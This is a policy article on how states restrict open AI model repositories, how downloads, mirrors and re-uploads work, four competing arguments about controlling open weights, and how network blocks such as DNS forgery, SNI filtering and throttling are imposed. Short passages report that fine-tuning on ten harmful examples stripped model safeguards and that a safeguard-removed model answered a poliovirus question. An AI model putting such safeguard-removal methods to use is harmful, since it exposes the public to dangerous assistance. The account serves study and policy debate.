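# National restrictions on open AI model repositories and their effect on the spread of models

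## Model repositories and the ways a state can restrict them

Model repositories are websites that store AI models and let people download them. The largest, Hugging Face, is run by a New York company and hosts millions of models. Alibaba's ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. Programmers in most countries depend on such sites for the models they run, adapt and study, and governments have begun to restrict how models are shared and used. Some block their residents from using a foreign repository. Others limit what their own companies may send abroad, or forbid the use of models from a rival country. Repositories also block some users themselves, sometimes because the law of their home country requires it. Developers have responded by copying models to other addresses and by building domestic platforms. Researchers and officials disagree about how much these restrictions and responses change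 who can use AI and what they can do with it.

### What a repository holds

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, a long list of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. They start out random, and during training a computer adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal study, describes weights as "just numbers", which do nothing until separate inference software carries out the operations they encode.

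An open-weight model is one whose makers publish its weights as files that anyone can download and run. Such a model is not necessarily open source, since many makers publish the weights but not the training data. The weights of a closed model such as GPT-4 stay on machines that the owner controls, and users send in questions and get answers back. The owner can cut off a customer or a whole country at any time, but nobody can do this to a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded.

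A model repository, or hub, stores such files along with datasets. Each model on Hugging Face has a folder that keeps earlier versions of its files and a "model card" that describes the model's limitations, according to the site's *Hub documentation*. The folder for GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, contains 26 files. One is a 665-byte description of the model's structure. The weights appear several times in formats for different software, mostly at 500 to 700 megabytes each. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Models Are Codes* that files in the older "pickle" format can run hidden commands when a user opens them, while the newer "safetensors" format allows only numerical data.

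Source code is mostly hosted outside model repositories, on code hosts such as GitHub, which Microsoft owns, or Gitee in China. But people publish models on GitHub too, so *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) analyses it alongside Hugging Face. Blocking a code host can also hinder someone who already has the weights, because llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers, is hosted on GitHub.

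### What happens in a download

To download a model, the user, or more often a program, specifies the model and a file, and may add a version. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the software takes the latest version if none is specified. The software joins these details to a base address, which Hugging Face's *Environment variables* lists as a setting that points to Hugging Face unless the user changes it. If a model's makers share it only with approved users, the software also sends a personal access token.

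The hub sends small files directly. For files larger than a few megabytes, it can redirect the software to a content delivery network, a separate set of servers for bulk traffic, as Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows. Once the files are saved to the user's disk, the model can run without contacting the hub.

The user can also check the copy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Hugging Face uses SHA-256 for large files, which produces a 64-character string that changes completely if a single weight is altered. A command in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* compares local files with the fingerprints on the hub. A match means that the two files are identical, but not that the file on the hub is safe. If the file and the fingerprint both come from the same unknown source, the check detects little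 more than transmission errors.

The time needed to transfer a model depends on its file size and the connection speed. The file size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes each one occupies. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits, and transfers in about 19 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. A model with one trillion parameters at 1 byte each takes up 1 terabyte and transfers in about 2.2 hours at the same speed.

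Recent releases cover this range and go beyond it. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked fifteen notable models that appeared on Hugging Face between mid-June and mid-July 2026, ranging from 556 million to 952 billion parameters. In the same month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The table applies the same calculation to several sizes. The bytes per parameter are assumptions, since developers choose different levels of precision.

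| Parameters | Bytes each | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 million | 2 | 1.1 GB | 9 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 7 billion | 0.5 | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 2.8 trillion | 1 | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 2.6 days |

Real transfers are slower because few connections hold their top speed for hours. Still, even the largest of these files fits on a few portable disks, which a traveller can carry across a border.

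Running a large model takes more hardware than downloading it. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), with room left for the text it is processing. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at 1 byte per parameter. These GPUs cost about $25,000 each at the time, or about $200,000 in total, not including the servers. The file would download in 54 minutes over a gigabit connection.

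Hardware is a high barrier for the largest models but hardly one for the smallest. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and some loss of quality, shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model enough to fit in an ordinary computer's memory. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces how llama.cpp made this practical from 2023 onwards.

### Four kinds of restriction

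Restrictions differ in who imposes them and at what point between developer and user they apply. A model's origin state is the country whose developers made it, and a receiving state is a country whose residents download or use it.

In a network block, a state interferes with connections between its own residents and a foreign site. China has blocked direct access to Hugging Face from the mainland since 2023. The files stay on the site, and users in other countries are unaffected. Large files can be served from a separate delivery network, so a censor can stop a download by blocking either the hub or that network.

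The host can also withhold a model, either by removing it for everybody or by geo-blocking, which means refusing to serve visitors from certain countries. Hosts do this on their own judgement as well as under legal orders. Gorwa and Veale recount an early voluntary removal. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from an extremist forum and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The company's chief executive at first proposed leaving it up with more warnings and without the one-click demonstration, but staff later blocked all access to it. A government can seek the same result by putting pressure on the company, without controlling anyone's internet connection.

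The state where a model is made can apply export controls, which forbid makers to send certain goods or information abroad or require them to get a licence first. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted weights that their makers had already published, and the government dropped it that May. The exemption reflects a practical difficulty, since a licence requirement can delay or prevent publication, but once the files are public there is no longer a single exporter to license.

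A ban on use regulates people in the receiving state but does not remove the files or block network access to them. In February 2025, for instance, Australia ordered its government agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their systems, but Australians could still download DeepSeek's weights privately. Such a ban works through inspection, procurement rules and fear of penalties, so it constrains ministries more than hobbyists.

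Most of these measures make a model harder to get, but not impossible. Getting it may take more time, money or skill, or carry legal risk, which may deter a casual user but not a determined one.

### Mirrors, re-uploads and domestic platforms

People who face a restriction have several ways to get the same file. The weights of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018 and Hugging Face lists as "bert-base-uncased", illustrate how these ways differ.

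A mirror is a second address that serves the same files as the original site, either from stored copies or by relaying requests. Users request a model such as BERT by its usual name, and only the base address changes. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a guide for users of a Chinese software library, shows the library using HF-Mirror by default, with the official address as the alternative. Mirrors can also be private. Zhao and colleagues tested their malware scanner on a mirrored copy of Hugging Face, with more than 705,000 models, inside the Chinese financial company Ant Group.

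If a user downloads the BERT file and publishes it from a different account, on Hugging Face or another site, the copy is called a re-upload. If the bits are the same, the hash is too, but the copy has a new name and a new owner, and it won't automatically receive Google's later corrections. Other users have to find it and decide whether to trust the person who posted it. Some caution is reasonable, because the scanner at Ant Group found 91 malicious models, though they were a tiny share of the total.

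Re-uploads are common even without a restriction. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined Hugging Face's download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, a repository called "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive", whose name marks it as a copy of an older image generator, accounted for 1.1% of downloads. The lmstudio-community account, which repackages other developers' models for desktop use, accounted for 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Repackagers of this sort usually compress or convert the weights, which changes the hash, so the original's hash can't be used to verify their version.

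A domestic platform is a repository or code host built within the country, with its own accounts, rules and uploads. BERT, for example, appears on ModelScope only if somebody uploads it, and the operator can refuse it or take it down. The platform can also carry models that were never on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face shut down, a domestic platform would keep working with the models it already had, unlike a mirror that only relays requests.

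### Access, adoption and capability

Diffusion, the spread of a model, covers access, adoption and capability. Access means people can obtain the model's files, adoption means they use the model, and capability means what those users can then do that they couldn't do before.

Access, adoption and capability can each change without the others. A student who downloads Llama 3.1 405B but owns only a laptop has access without adoption or new capability, because the laptop cannot run the model. A firm that replaces one translation model with an equally good one has adopted something new but gained no capability. A block can therefore cut access sharply without reducing capability if users already hold a comparable model. Solaiman and colleagues use "access" more broadly, to include the hardware, software and skill needed to use a model. Their term "availability" is closest to access in the narrow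 sense.

Researchers can test access fairly easily by trying the download, but adoption is harder to measure. Most use download counts, which include automated downloads as well as those made by people. Longpre and colleagues mention a widely used program whose automatic tests keep downloading one small model that hardly anyone uses. They count at most one download per user per day, and in much of their analysis they ignore downloads of models more than a year old. *The ATOM Report* (2026) adds a second measure, the number of new models that developers build on top of an existing one. Neither measure captures everything under a restriction, because a mirror that serves stored copies need not report its traffic to Hugging Face. There is no comparable record of capability, so studying it means looking at what people and firms produce.

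### Why so few sites host so many models

According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), researchers once shared models through university websites or GitHub, and users had to rebuild the surrounding software by hand. In 2019, Hugging Face began distributing versions of BERT and GPT-2 with a software library that loads a model in one line of code.

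In July 2024, Zhao and colleagues counted the models on fifteen major hubs and found 752,269 on Hugging Face, about 89% of the total. The runner-up, Spark NLP, had 41,346, and ModelScope had 5,749. Datasets were less concentrated, with Kaggle listing about twice as many as Hugging Face. Hugging Face now has more than 3 million models, according to its documentation.

Raw counts exaggerate the variety on offer because most of these models attract little interest. Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of them have fewer than 200 downloads each. Longpre and colleagues found that the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025 made up 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's report attributes the same percentage to just 200 models, apparently a misreading of that sample.) Someone who wanted to preserve most of what people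 download would need to copy thousands of models rather than millions.

Models are concentrated on Hugging Face partly because it is convenient. Lee and colleagues describe how popular programs have Hugging Face built in as the source for models, and how the scripts that convert models for home computers expect files in its format. In February 2026 the core team behind llama.cpp joined the company. Another reason is that competitors can publish there without giving a rival an advantage. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD have all invested in Hugging Face, and the company reportedly turned down a $500 million offer from Nvidia to avoid having a single dominant investor.

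Under this arrangement, a government can restrict a great deal by targeting one address or one company. Blocking Hugging Face breaks the default settings of software across a country, and an order from the US government to the company could affect users everywhere. However, users can replace the default address in the same software by changing one line.

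## Four views on whether open models can be controlled across borders

Changing one line of code can get a user past a block, but that does not mean many users will do it, or that the block has failed if some do. Much of the disagreement about controlling open models is about this difference between what people can do and what they actually do. The disagreement became more urgent in July 2026, when the American and Chinese governments both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models, as Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

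Four positions recur. The one-copy argument is that nobody can contain a model after its release. The friction argument is that a state doesn't need to contain it, because inconvenience will keep most people away. The chokepoint argument is that control works at a few places, such as large cloud companies, and hardly anywhere else. The backfire argument is that restrictions drive use out of sight and help rivals. Supporters mostly make these arguments in essays and opinion pieces that don't list premises, so the numbered versions are reconstructions. Some writers hold more than one of these positions.

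### Published weights cannot be contained

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes a compact statement of the one-copy argument from the AI reporter Tony Peng, only to reject it. Peng says that people share published weights "globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop law-abiding American companies while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Companies that favour open models concede part of this. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted describes released weights as "beyond the original developer's control". Spelled out, the argument runs:

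1. Anyone can copy a model's weights perfectly and at almost no cost, and the copies do not wear out.
2. A published model soon has so many holders that at least one of them will go on sharing it.
3. One shared copy is enough to give everyone else access again.
4. Therefore no state can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it.

Nobody seriously disputes the claim about copying. The claim about holders depends on a calculation. If n people hold the file and each independently has a chance p of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 500 holders and a 1% chance each, this comes to 99.3%, so the file is very likely to get out even if almost every holder is unwilling to share it.

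When p is small, the chance that at least one holder shares the model depends almost entirely on p times n. If each holder is ten times less likely to share, ten times as many holders make up for it, so 5,000 holders at 0.1% again give 99.3%. Popular models have many more holders than that, but about half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. With 200 holders, the chance is 87% if p is 1% but only 18% if p is 0.1%, so an obscure model could disappear.

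The calculation assumes that holders decide independently, which is doubtful because a new law or a well-publicised prosecution affects every holder in a country at once. Suppose all 500 holders live in one country, where the authorities have a 90% chance of cracking down and a 10% chance of staying relaxed. If they crack down, nobody shares. If they stay relaxed, each holder shares with a probability of 10%. The average holder still has a 1% chance of sharing, but the chance that anybody shares is now only 10%, and adding more holders in that country won't raise it. The table spreads the same 500 people over more countries, assuming that each government decides separately whether to crack down.

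| Situation of the 500 holders | Chance that at least one shares |
|---|---|
| All decide independently | 99.3% |
| All in one country | 10% |
| Ten countries, 50 holders in each | 65% |
| Fifty countries, 10 holders in each | 97% |

A model's protection from national bans depends less on how many people hold it than on how many different governments they live under. Popular models are well protected because they have holders in dozens of countries, some of them hostile to whichever state wants the model gone. A coordinated ban by many governments would weaken this protection.

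The formula also assumes that all holders are equally willing to share, and correcting this strengthens the one-copy argument. If five of the 500 are certain to share and the other 495 never would, the average probability of sharing is still 1%, but the chance that at least one holder shares is 100%. Some accounts do routinely repackage and re-upload other developers' models. On balance, the second premise seems to hold for well-known models.

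The third premise is much weaker. A surviving copy restores access only for people who learn that it exists, find it, trust whoever posted it and have hardware that can run the model. The risk of malicious files makes trust a real obstacle. If half of the interested users found the copy, half of those trusted it and half of those could run it, one in eight would use the model. A surviving copy also doesn't update, so people would have to repeat these steps to get the developer's next release.

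A defender can reply that one in eight is enough if the worry is misuse, because someone who wants a model badly enough will search for it, take the risk, and can then pass a clean copy to others. That is a fair point about determined people, but it doesn't show that a restriction leaves ordinary use unchanged, which governments often care about more.

Official practice supports the one-copy argument less than it might seem to, because governments can have other reasons for exempting published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes the exemption for these weights in the American export rule of January 2025. But Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* attributes that exemption partly to politics, citing the backlash against a Californian bill that would have covered open models.

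### Friction is enough

The friction argument comes from the study of censorship. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad, can get around it. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that a barrier with such gaps suits the government's purposes.

Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means threatening people with punishment, and flooding means burying unwelcome information under other material. Friction means making information harder to reach, by slowing or blocking a website, deleting posts or rearranging search results. In an interview for The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts called it "censorship through inconvenience". It works like a tax, paid in time, money and annoyance, and people who want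 something badly enough can still pay. Applied to AI models, the argument would run:

1. Most users are impatient, so a small extra cost makes them give up or choose something else.
2. The state's aim depends on what most people do, and it can tolerate a determined minority.
3. A leaky block costs the state less than a complete one, in lost trade and research and in public anger.
4. Therefore a state can get most of what it wants from a block that many people could evade.

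Roberts's evidence for the first premise includes a 2015 survey of urban residents in China. About 60% had used the internet, and 52% of those users, or about 31% of all respondents, knew that the firewall existed and that people could get around it. Only 5% of respondents had ever done so, roughly one in six of those who knew it was possible. The rest of those who knew mostly said that they didn't know how or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear.

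A comparison with Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, also supports this. About 1.7% of internet users there posted on Twitter each day in 2014, compared with at most 0.2% on the mainland. The firewall explains only part of the difference, because mainland users also had a popular local alternative, Sina Weibo.

These results may not carry over to AI models. The people who got past the firewall tended to be young, educated and able to read English, as many AI developers are, so a survey of the general urban population probably overstates the share of developers a block would stop. An engineer also needs to get past a block only once to download a model and pass it to a whole company, whereas someone who wants to read Twitter has to get past it on every visit.

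But users have to repeat the effort of getting around a block, because new models appear every week and software that fetches files automatically breaks each time it meets the block. A company may also prohibit VPNs. Students and beginners, who have the least patience and skill, are probably affected as much as Roberts's theory would suggest, and some of them would otherwise have become developers.

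The second premise is true for some aims and false for others. A government that wants its citizens to rely on domestic technology can ignore a few thousand people who don't, but a government that fears a pandemic can't, because a single competent user might be enough to cause one. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. If such answers are accurate and useful, making the models inconvenient to get is a poor defence. Much of the disagreement between Peng and people who favour bans arises because they have different users in mind.

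Roberts contrasts China with North Korea, which has few economic ties to lose. A complete block seriously harms a country that trades and does research with the rest of the world. Roberts told Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that a tax lets people reach what "they really want, but still discourages most people". Visible censorship also tends to provoke people. One experiment in *Censored* compared similar social media users who had written similar posts, some of which censors had deleted. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing on the topic and to complain about censorship. In another experiment, people who saw a simulated block page were more likely to keep looking for information about the blocked article's subject.

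According to Roberts, friction also fails in a crisis, when people need information for their own safety, and when the state blocks entertainment that people are used to. China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014 led to a surge in VPN downloads, and the new VPN users could then also reach Twitter and Wikipedia. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect.

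An AI repository looks a little like Instagram in that its users depend on it daily and would notice at once if it vanished. The theory therefore predicts that a block will hold better if the state introduces it gradually and users have a good substitute. It does not predict what a country's developers will then be able to build. Roberts studied access to information and told Chen that the book barely addresses how censorship affects action or opinion.

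In an industrial-policy version of the argument, users are still impatient, but the state's aim is to build up a domestic repository. Users who give up on a foreign repository go to the domestic one. Their uploads and accounts make it more useful, which attracts more users, until people would stay even if the block ended. Sina Weibo is an encouraging precedent, because Twitter's absence left it with an enormous home market.

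The comparison is limited because people join a social network to talk to friends, who mostly live in the same country, while developers visit a repository for models that often come from abroad. A domestic repository therefore needs someone to keep bringing in foreign models. Protection can also harm the country that uses it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices, and argues that a ban lowers the incentive to innovate and invites other countries to retaliate. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that customers choosing a free model over an expensive one is ordinary competition. A government with strategic motives might accept these drawbacks. The success of its policy would then depend on whether the domestic platform becomes good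 enough.

### Control works only at certain points

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, grants that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam thinks that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". Other writers disagree about which points those are, but the general argument looks like this:

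1. Controls on weights that are already circulating achieve little.
2. To come out at all, or to reach many users, a model depends on a few companies that a government can regulate: its developer, large hosts and clouds, and chipmakers.
3. The users whom the government worries about cannot easily do without those companies.
4. Therefore controls on those companies can work where controls on circulating files fail.

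In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) examine what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Their answers differ by chokepoint. An article in Lawfare argues that the debate over open models "resorts to absolutes" and that the risks should be examined component by component.

The case for control before release is the simplest, because the developer still has the only copies. The January 2025 rule did not control the release of open models, because it exempted published weights. Even among closed models, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains, it covered only those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Just Security's essay on export controls considers controls on open models likely to be "porous and ineffective", because intermediaries and thieves can get around any rule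 about who may receive a file. It proposes deciding before each model's release how openly to share it. Developers would assess the risks, with independent oversight. A model that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers, while less risky models would stay open to all. The assessment would count only the risk a model adds to that of existing open models, so a model that can do no more than those would pass. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly favours openness where developers and governments can manage the risks.

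One objection to national controls is that a government can hold back only its own developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, based on studies from 2024 and 2025. If that gap still holds, a government that keeps a leading model closed can expect an open one of similar ability within about a year, quite possibly from another country. The control would then provide a delay rather than lasting safety. The delay could be valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software that the model could attack, but much less so if nobody has a plan for it.

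In the United States, such a control might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. The American government has so far been reluctant to adopt such a control. According to MacCarthy, its voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models as of August 2026.

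MacCarthy gives more weight to model hosts and cloud companies. Someone who wants a banned model would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and "those services can be reached by a US ban". This is convincing for the largest models, because the graphics processors needed to run a model like Llama 3.1 405B cost so much that many users have to rent them. It is much less convincing for small models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (a paper with the same main title as the LessWrong essay), points to programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on consumer machines without a cloud company.

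MacCarthy also concedes that American law does not easily reach foreign clouds, and proposes cooperating with China to close the gap. The United States would make safety compliance a condition of entering its market, for both open and closed models, which would give it something to bargain with. A state with a smaller market and no major cloud companies has little such leverage. The argument for controlling hosts and clouds therefore applies mostly to the United States, and perhaps China.

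An episode in June 2026 shows how strong control over a hosted model can be. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while similar capabilities exist elsewhere.

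The restriction ended because the government withdrew it in exchange for something. While the order stood, one letter to one company had cut off everybody. No letter could have done this to an open-weight model with copies on thousands of private disks, though a similar order could have removed it from Hugging Face and the big American clouds. The case is also awkward for supporters of the chokepoint argument because the government meant to exclude foreigners but excluded Americans too.

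The last candidate is computing hardware, which is scarce and heavily concentrated. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large GPU clusters and China has about 15%. They also show that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offer GPUs.

Gomes describes a proposal called FlexHEG, which would fit AI chips with an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to check how their owners use them. As a start, the chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, and chips that failed to report to an oversight authority at intervals would lose some of their abilities. Gomes presents this as a way to keep weights open, because the safeguard would be in the machine rather than the file. That is hard to accept for the most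 capable models, because a user who downloads one but can run it only on approved machines gains much less than open weights normally offer.

These controls would also be hard to put into practice, because chips already in use would work without them for years and chipmakers would have to agree to build them in. Gomes answers that rules for new chips would gradually cover more of the total, as with the phase-out of leaded petrol, and that the controls are worth having even if some people get around them. But small models run on ordinary computers, which nobody proposes to control in this way.

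Some people who favour chokepoints think that hardware is the wrong one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* warns against overrating chip controls in the long run, and puts more weight on the places where people use AI, such as cloud services and identity checks. That is reasonable for commercial users, who need reliable services and have reputations to protect. It does little to control someone who has a downloaded model and a suitable computer, so here too the argument works best for large models and large organisations.

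### Restriction backfires

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the fullest case that restrictions can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, but they can download a small one and adapt it to local needs. If they lose that option and get nothing in return, Gomes expects them to turn to informal channels or to foreign companies over which Western regulators have no power. Other writers stress what happens to the country that imposes the restriction. Together their case comes to this:

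1. People who lose access to a model still want one.
2. Many of them turn to hidden copies, foreign clouds or models from rival countries.
3. The restricting state then knows less about how people use AI, and its rivals gain users and influence.
4. Therefore a restriction can leave the state that imposes it worse off than before.

The first premise contradicts the friction argument, which holds that most people give up or accept a substitute. Gomes's evidence comes from related fields. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice said it had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

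Both examples show that some people evade restrictions, but not how many were deterred. A smuggler's turnover doesn't measure what buyers would have spent in an open market, and the Gartner figure counts an organisation whether one employee broke the rule or a thousand did. The examples are also only indirect evidence about blocked repositories, because they concern chips and public AI services. Gomes writes only that restrictions "may" displace risks, and expects less displacement where a government also offers an approved alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud.

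MacCarthy accepts that a ban would push dangerous models underground but sees this as an advantage, because ordinary companies would then avoid them as they avoid stolen credit cards and other dark-web goods. Suppose 1,000 firms use a model, 900 of them through a cloud service that keeps records and 100 on their own machines. A ban reduces the total to 300, all on their own machines. Use has fallen by 70%, as MacCarthy would want, but unrecorded use has tripled, which is what Gomes would fear. Which change matters more depends on whether the harm comes from widespread use or from the few users whose activity goes unrecorded.

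Restricting a repository probably reduces visibility less than restricting a cloud service, because Hugging Face can record that someone downloaded a model but not what they did with it afterwards. A state that blocks the site loses some download statistics, and its residents may lose malware warnings and corrections from the developer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* makes a more modest claim that this objection doesn't refute, that broad export controls may "reduce visibility into where models are actually going".

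Gomes also argues that restricting weights does not address the real danger, which is that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further. In an experiment Gomes cites, ten harmful examples were enough to break the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model for under 20 cents, and the attack also worked on an open Llama model. Closed models are therefore vulnerable too, at least when the company lets customers fine-tune them, but the company can inspect the training examples or withdraw the service. Nobody can do either with a downloaded model, so the experiment does not show that open and closed models are equally hard to control.

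The claim about rivals has more data behind it, though the data do not fully support the conclusion. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers had built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. Governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford to train their own models will build on whatever is open. The essay predicts that stopping American companies from publishing weights would "redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models".

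These downloads make the prediction plausible because they show that Chinese models are attractive and could fill a gap. But they took place while American companies were still free to publish, so they are not evidence of what an American restriction would do. According to the essay, downloads also do not by themselves turn into products or revenue. The essay accepts that export controls "may buy time", a view shared by many of the people it criticises.

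Blocks on foreign models could also lead countries to develop separate AI ecosystems. Tech Policy Press expects allies and neutral countries to start building their own alternatives if American policy looks protectionist or unpredictable. That would harm the United States if it wants to influence how others develop AI. But a country that blocks foreign sites to build up its own industry wants a separate ecosystem.

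### What would settle the disagreement

The four views differ partly in their aims, and evidence cannot resolve that difference. Someone who fears a single terrorist will judge the same block differently from someone who wants to protect a domestic industry. The rest of the disagreement depends on five factual questions.

The first is how much a network block reduces access. The friction argument holds only if the block causes a large and lasting drop in access among ordinary users. If most developers got around a block within days, Roberts's theory would not apply well to them, and the one-copy argument would be close to right about use as well as possession.

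The one-copy argument requires only that some copy survives somewhere, but everyday access requires a mirror that stays online, keeps up with new releases and has users' trust. A mirror that the state tolerates is weak evidence against containment, because the state might be able to shut it down if it tried. A mirror that stayed online despite serious attempts to remove it would be much stronger evidence.

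Third, the industrial-policy version of the friction view depends on whether domestic platforms become real substitutes for foreign ones. A platform is a real substitute if developers upload original work there and would stay if the foreign site came back. If it mostly holds copies of foreign models, the country still depends on developers abroad, even if its residents never visit a foreign site.

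The fourth question is whether hosts or origin states can limit the spread of models more effectively than a state that blocks foreign sites. According to the chokepoint argument, they can, at least for large models. The argument would be weaker if a model remained just as easy to find and run after a major host removed it, or if foreign developers matched a withheld model within weeks.

Finally, it is unclear whether losing access changes which models people adopt. If the backfire argument is right, users will keep their old model through hidden channels or move to a rival's, whereas under the friction argument many will settle for whatever is convenient. Download counts alone cannot distinguish these outcomes, because they omit both users who move to an unrecorded mirror and users who give up.

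## How much access network blocks remove

How much access a network block removes depends on how reliably the state can interrupt direct connections and on who has another way to reach the site. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, whereas the states that blocked all of GitHub later restored access, in some cases within two days.

### How a state interrupts a connection

Batke and Edelson's *Censorship* describes how China uses machines called middleboxes to interrupt connections. Most of them sit beside a cable and receive copies of the traffic on it. A middlebox in this position can't stop a message already on its way, but it can send a forged reply, which usually arrives before the real one because the middlebox is closer to the user than the foreign server is.

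When someone in Shanghai tries to download a model from Hugging Face, their computer first requests the numerical address of huggingface.co from a domain name system (DNS) server. A filtering device near the border detects the name and sends back a wrong address, often one belonging to an unrelated company such as Facebook or Dropbox. The computer tries to connect there, and the download fails. The DNS server may also store the false address and give it to later users. Batke and Edelson cite a 2014 study in which more than 99.85% of about 150,000 DNS servers in China gave false answers of this kind.

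Russia can block sites without forging addresses, because its law requires internet providers to look up site addresses in a national directory from which the state can delete entries. The Insider's *Russia uses new website blocking method* reports that the activist project Na Svyazi checked 50 sites in February 2026 and found 13 missing from the directory. Users' browsers reported that these sites did not exist, but people whose provider used a different directory could still open them.

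Even if the computer gets the right address, the state can block that address by having routers at the border discard everything sent to it. This is easy to do but can also block unrelated sites, because many can share one address, especially on the delivery networks that handle large files. That may explain why *Hugging Face*, a developer's online notes in Chinese, lists one of the company's file-transfer servers on Amazon's delivery network as directly reachable. But reaching that server is not enough for a normal download, because the software first has to request the file from huggingface.co.

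A network can next block a site when the user's computer opens an encrypted connection. The computer's first message normally includes the site's name in readable text, so that a server hosting several sites can identify the right one. This field is called the server name indication (SNI). A middlebox can compare the name with a list of banned sites and send both computers a forged instruction to disconnect. China's system then rejects new connections between the same two machines for about 90 seconds. Batke and Edelson point out that this is long enough for many users to decide that the site is unreliable and give up.

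Finally, a state can throttle a site, which means slowing its traffic without cutting it off. Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, confirmed in February 2026 that it was throttling the messaging app Telegram. Throttling could be very effective against a model repository because the files are so large. At 1 megabit per second, the 665-byte description of GPT-2 would arrive almost at once, but a 140-gigabyte model would take about 13 days. Someone who tested the site by opening a few pages might not notice the throttling.

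China combines several of these methods, so a user who gets past one may run into another, but none is perfect. Since April 2024, China has also filtered QUIC, a newer protocol for fast connections. Batke and Edelson report that this filter stops about half or more of the banned connections in the middle of the night, but only a small minority during the day, when there is too much traffic for it to handle.

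A VPN avoids all these filters, but the state can try to block the VPN too. In *Huggingface not accessible to china*, a thread on the company's forum, one user reported trying about a dozen VPN servers without success before reaching the site with a New Zealand SIM card.

### Why one repository is hard to block

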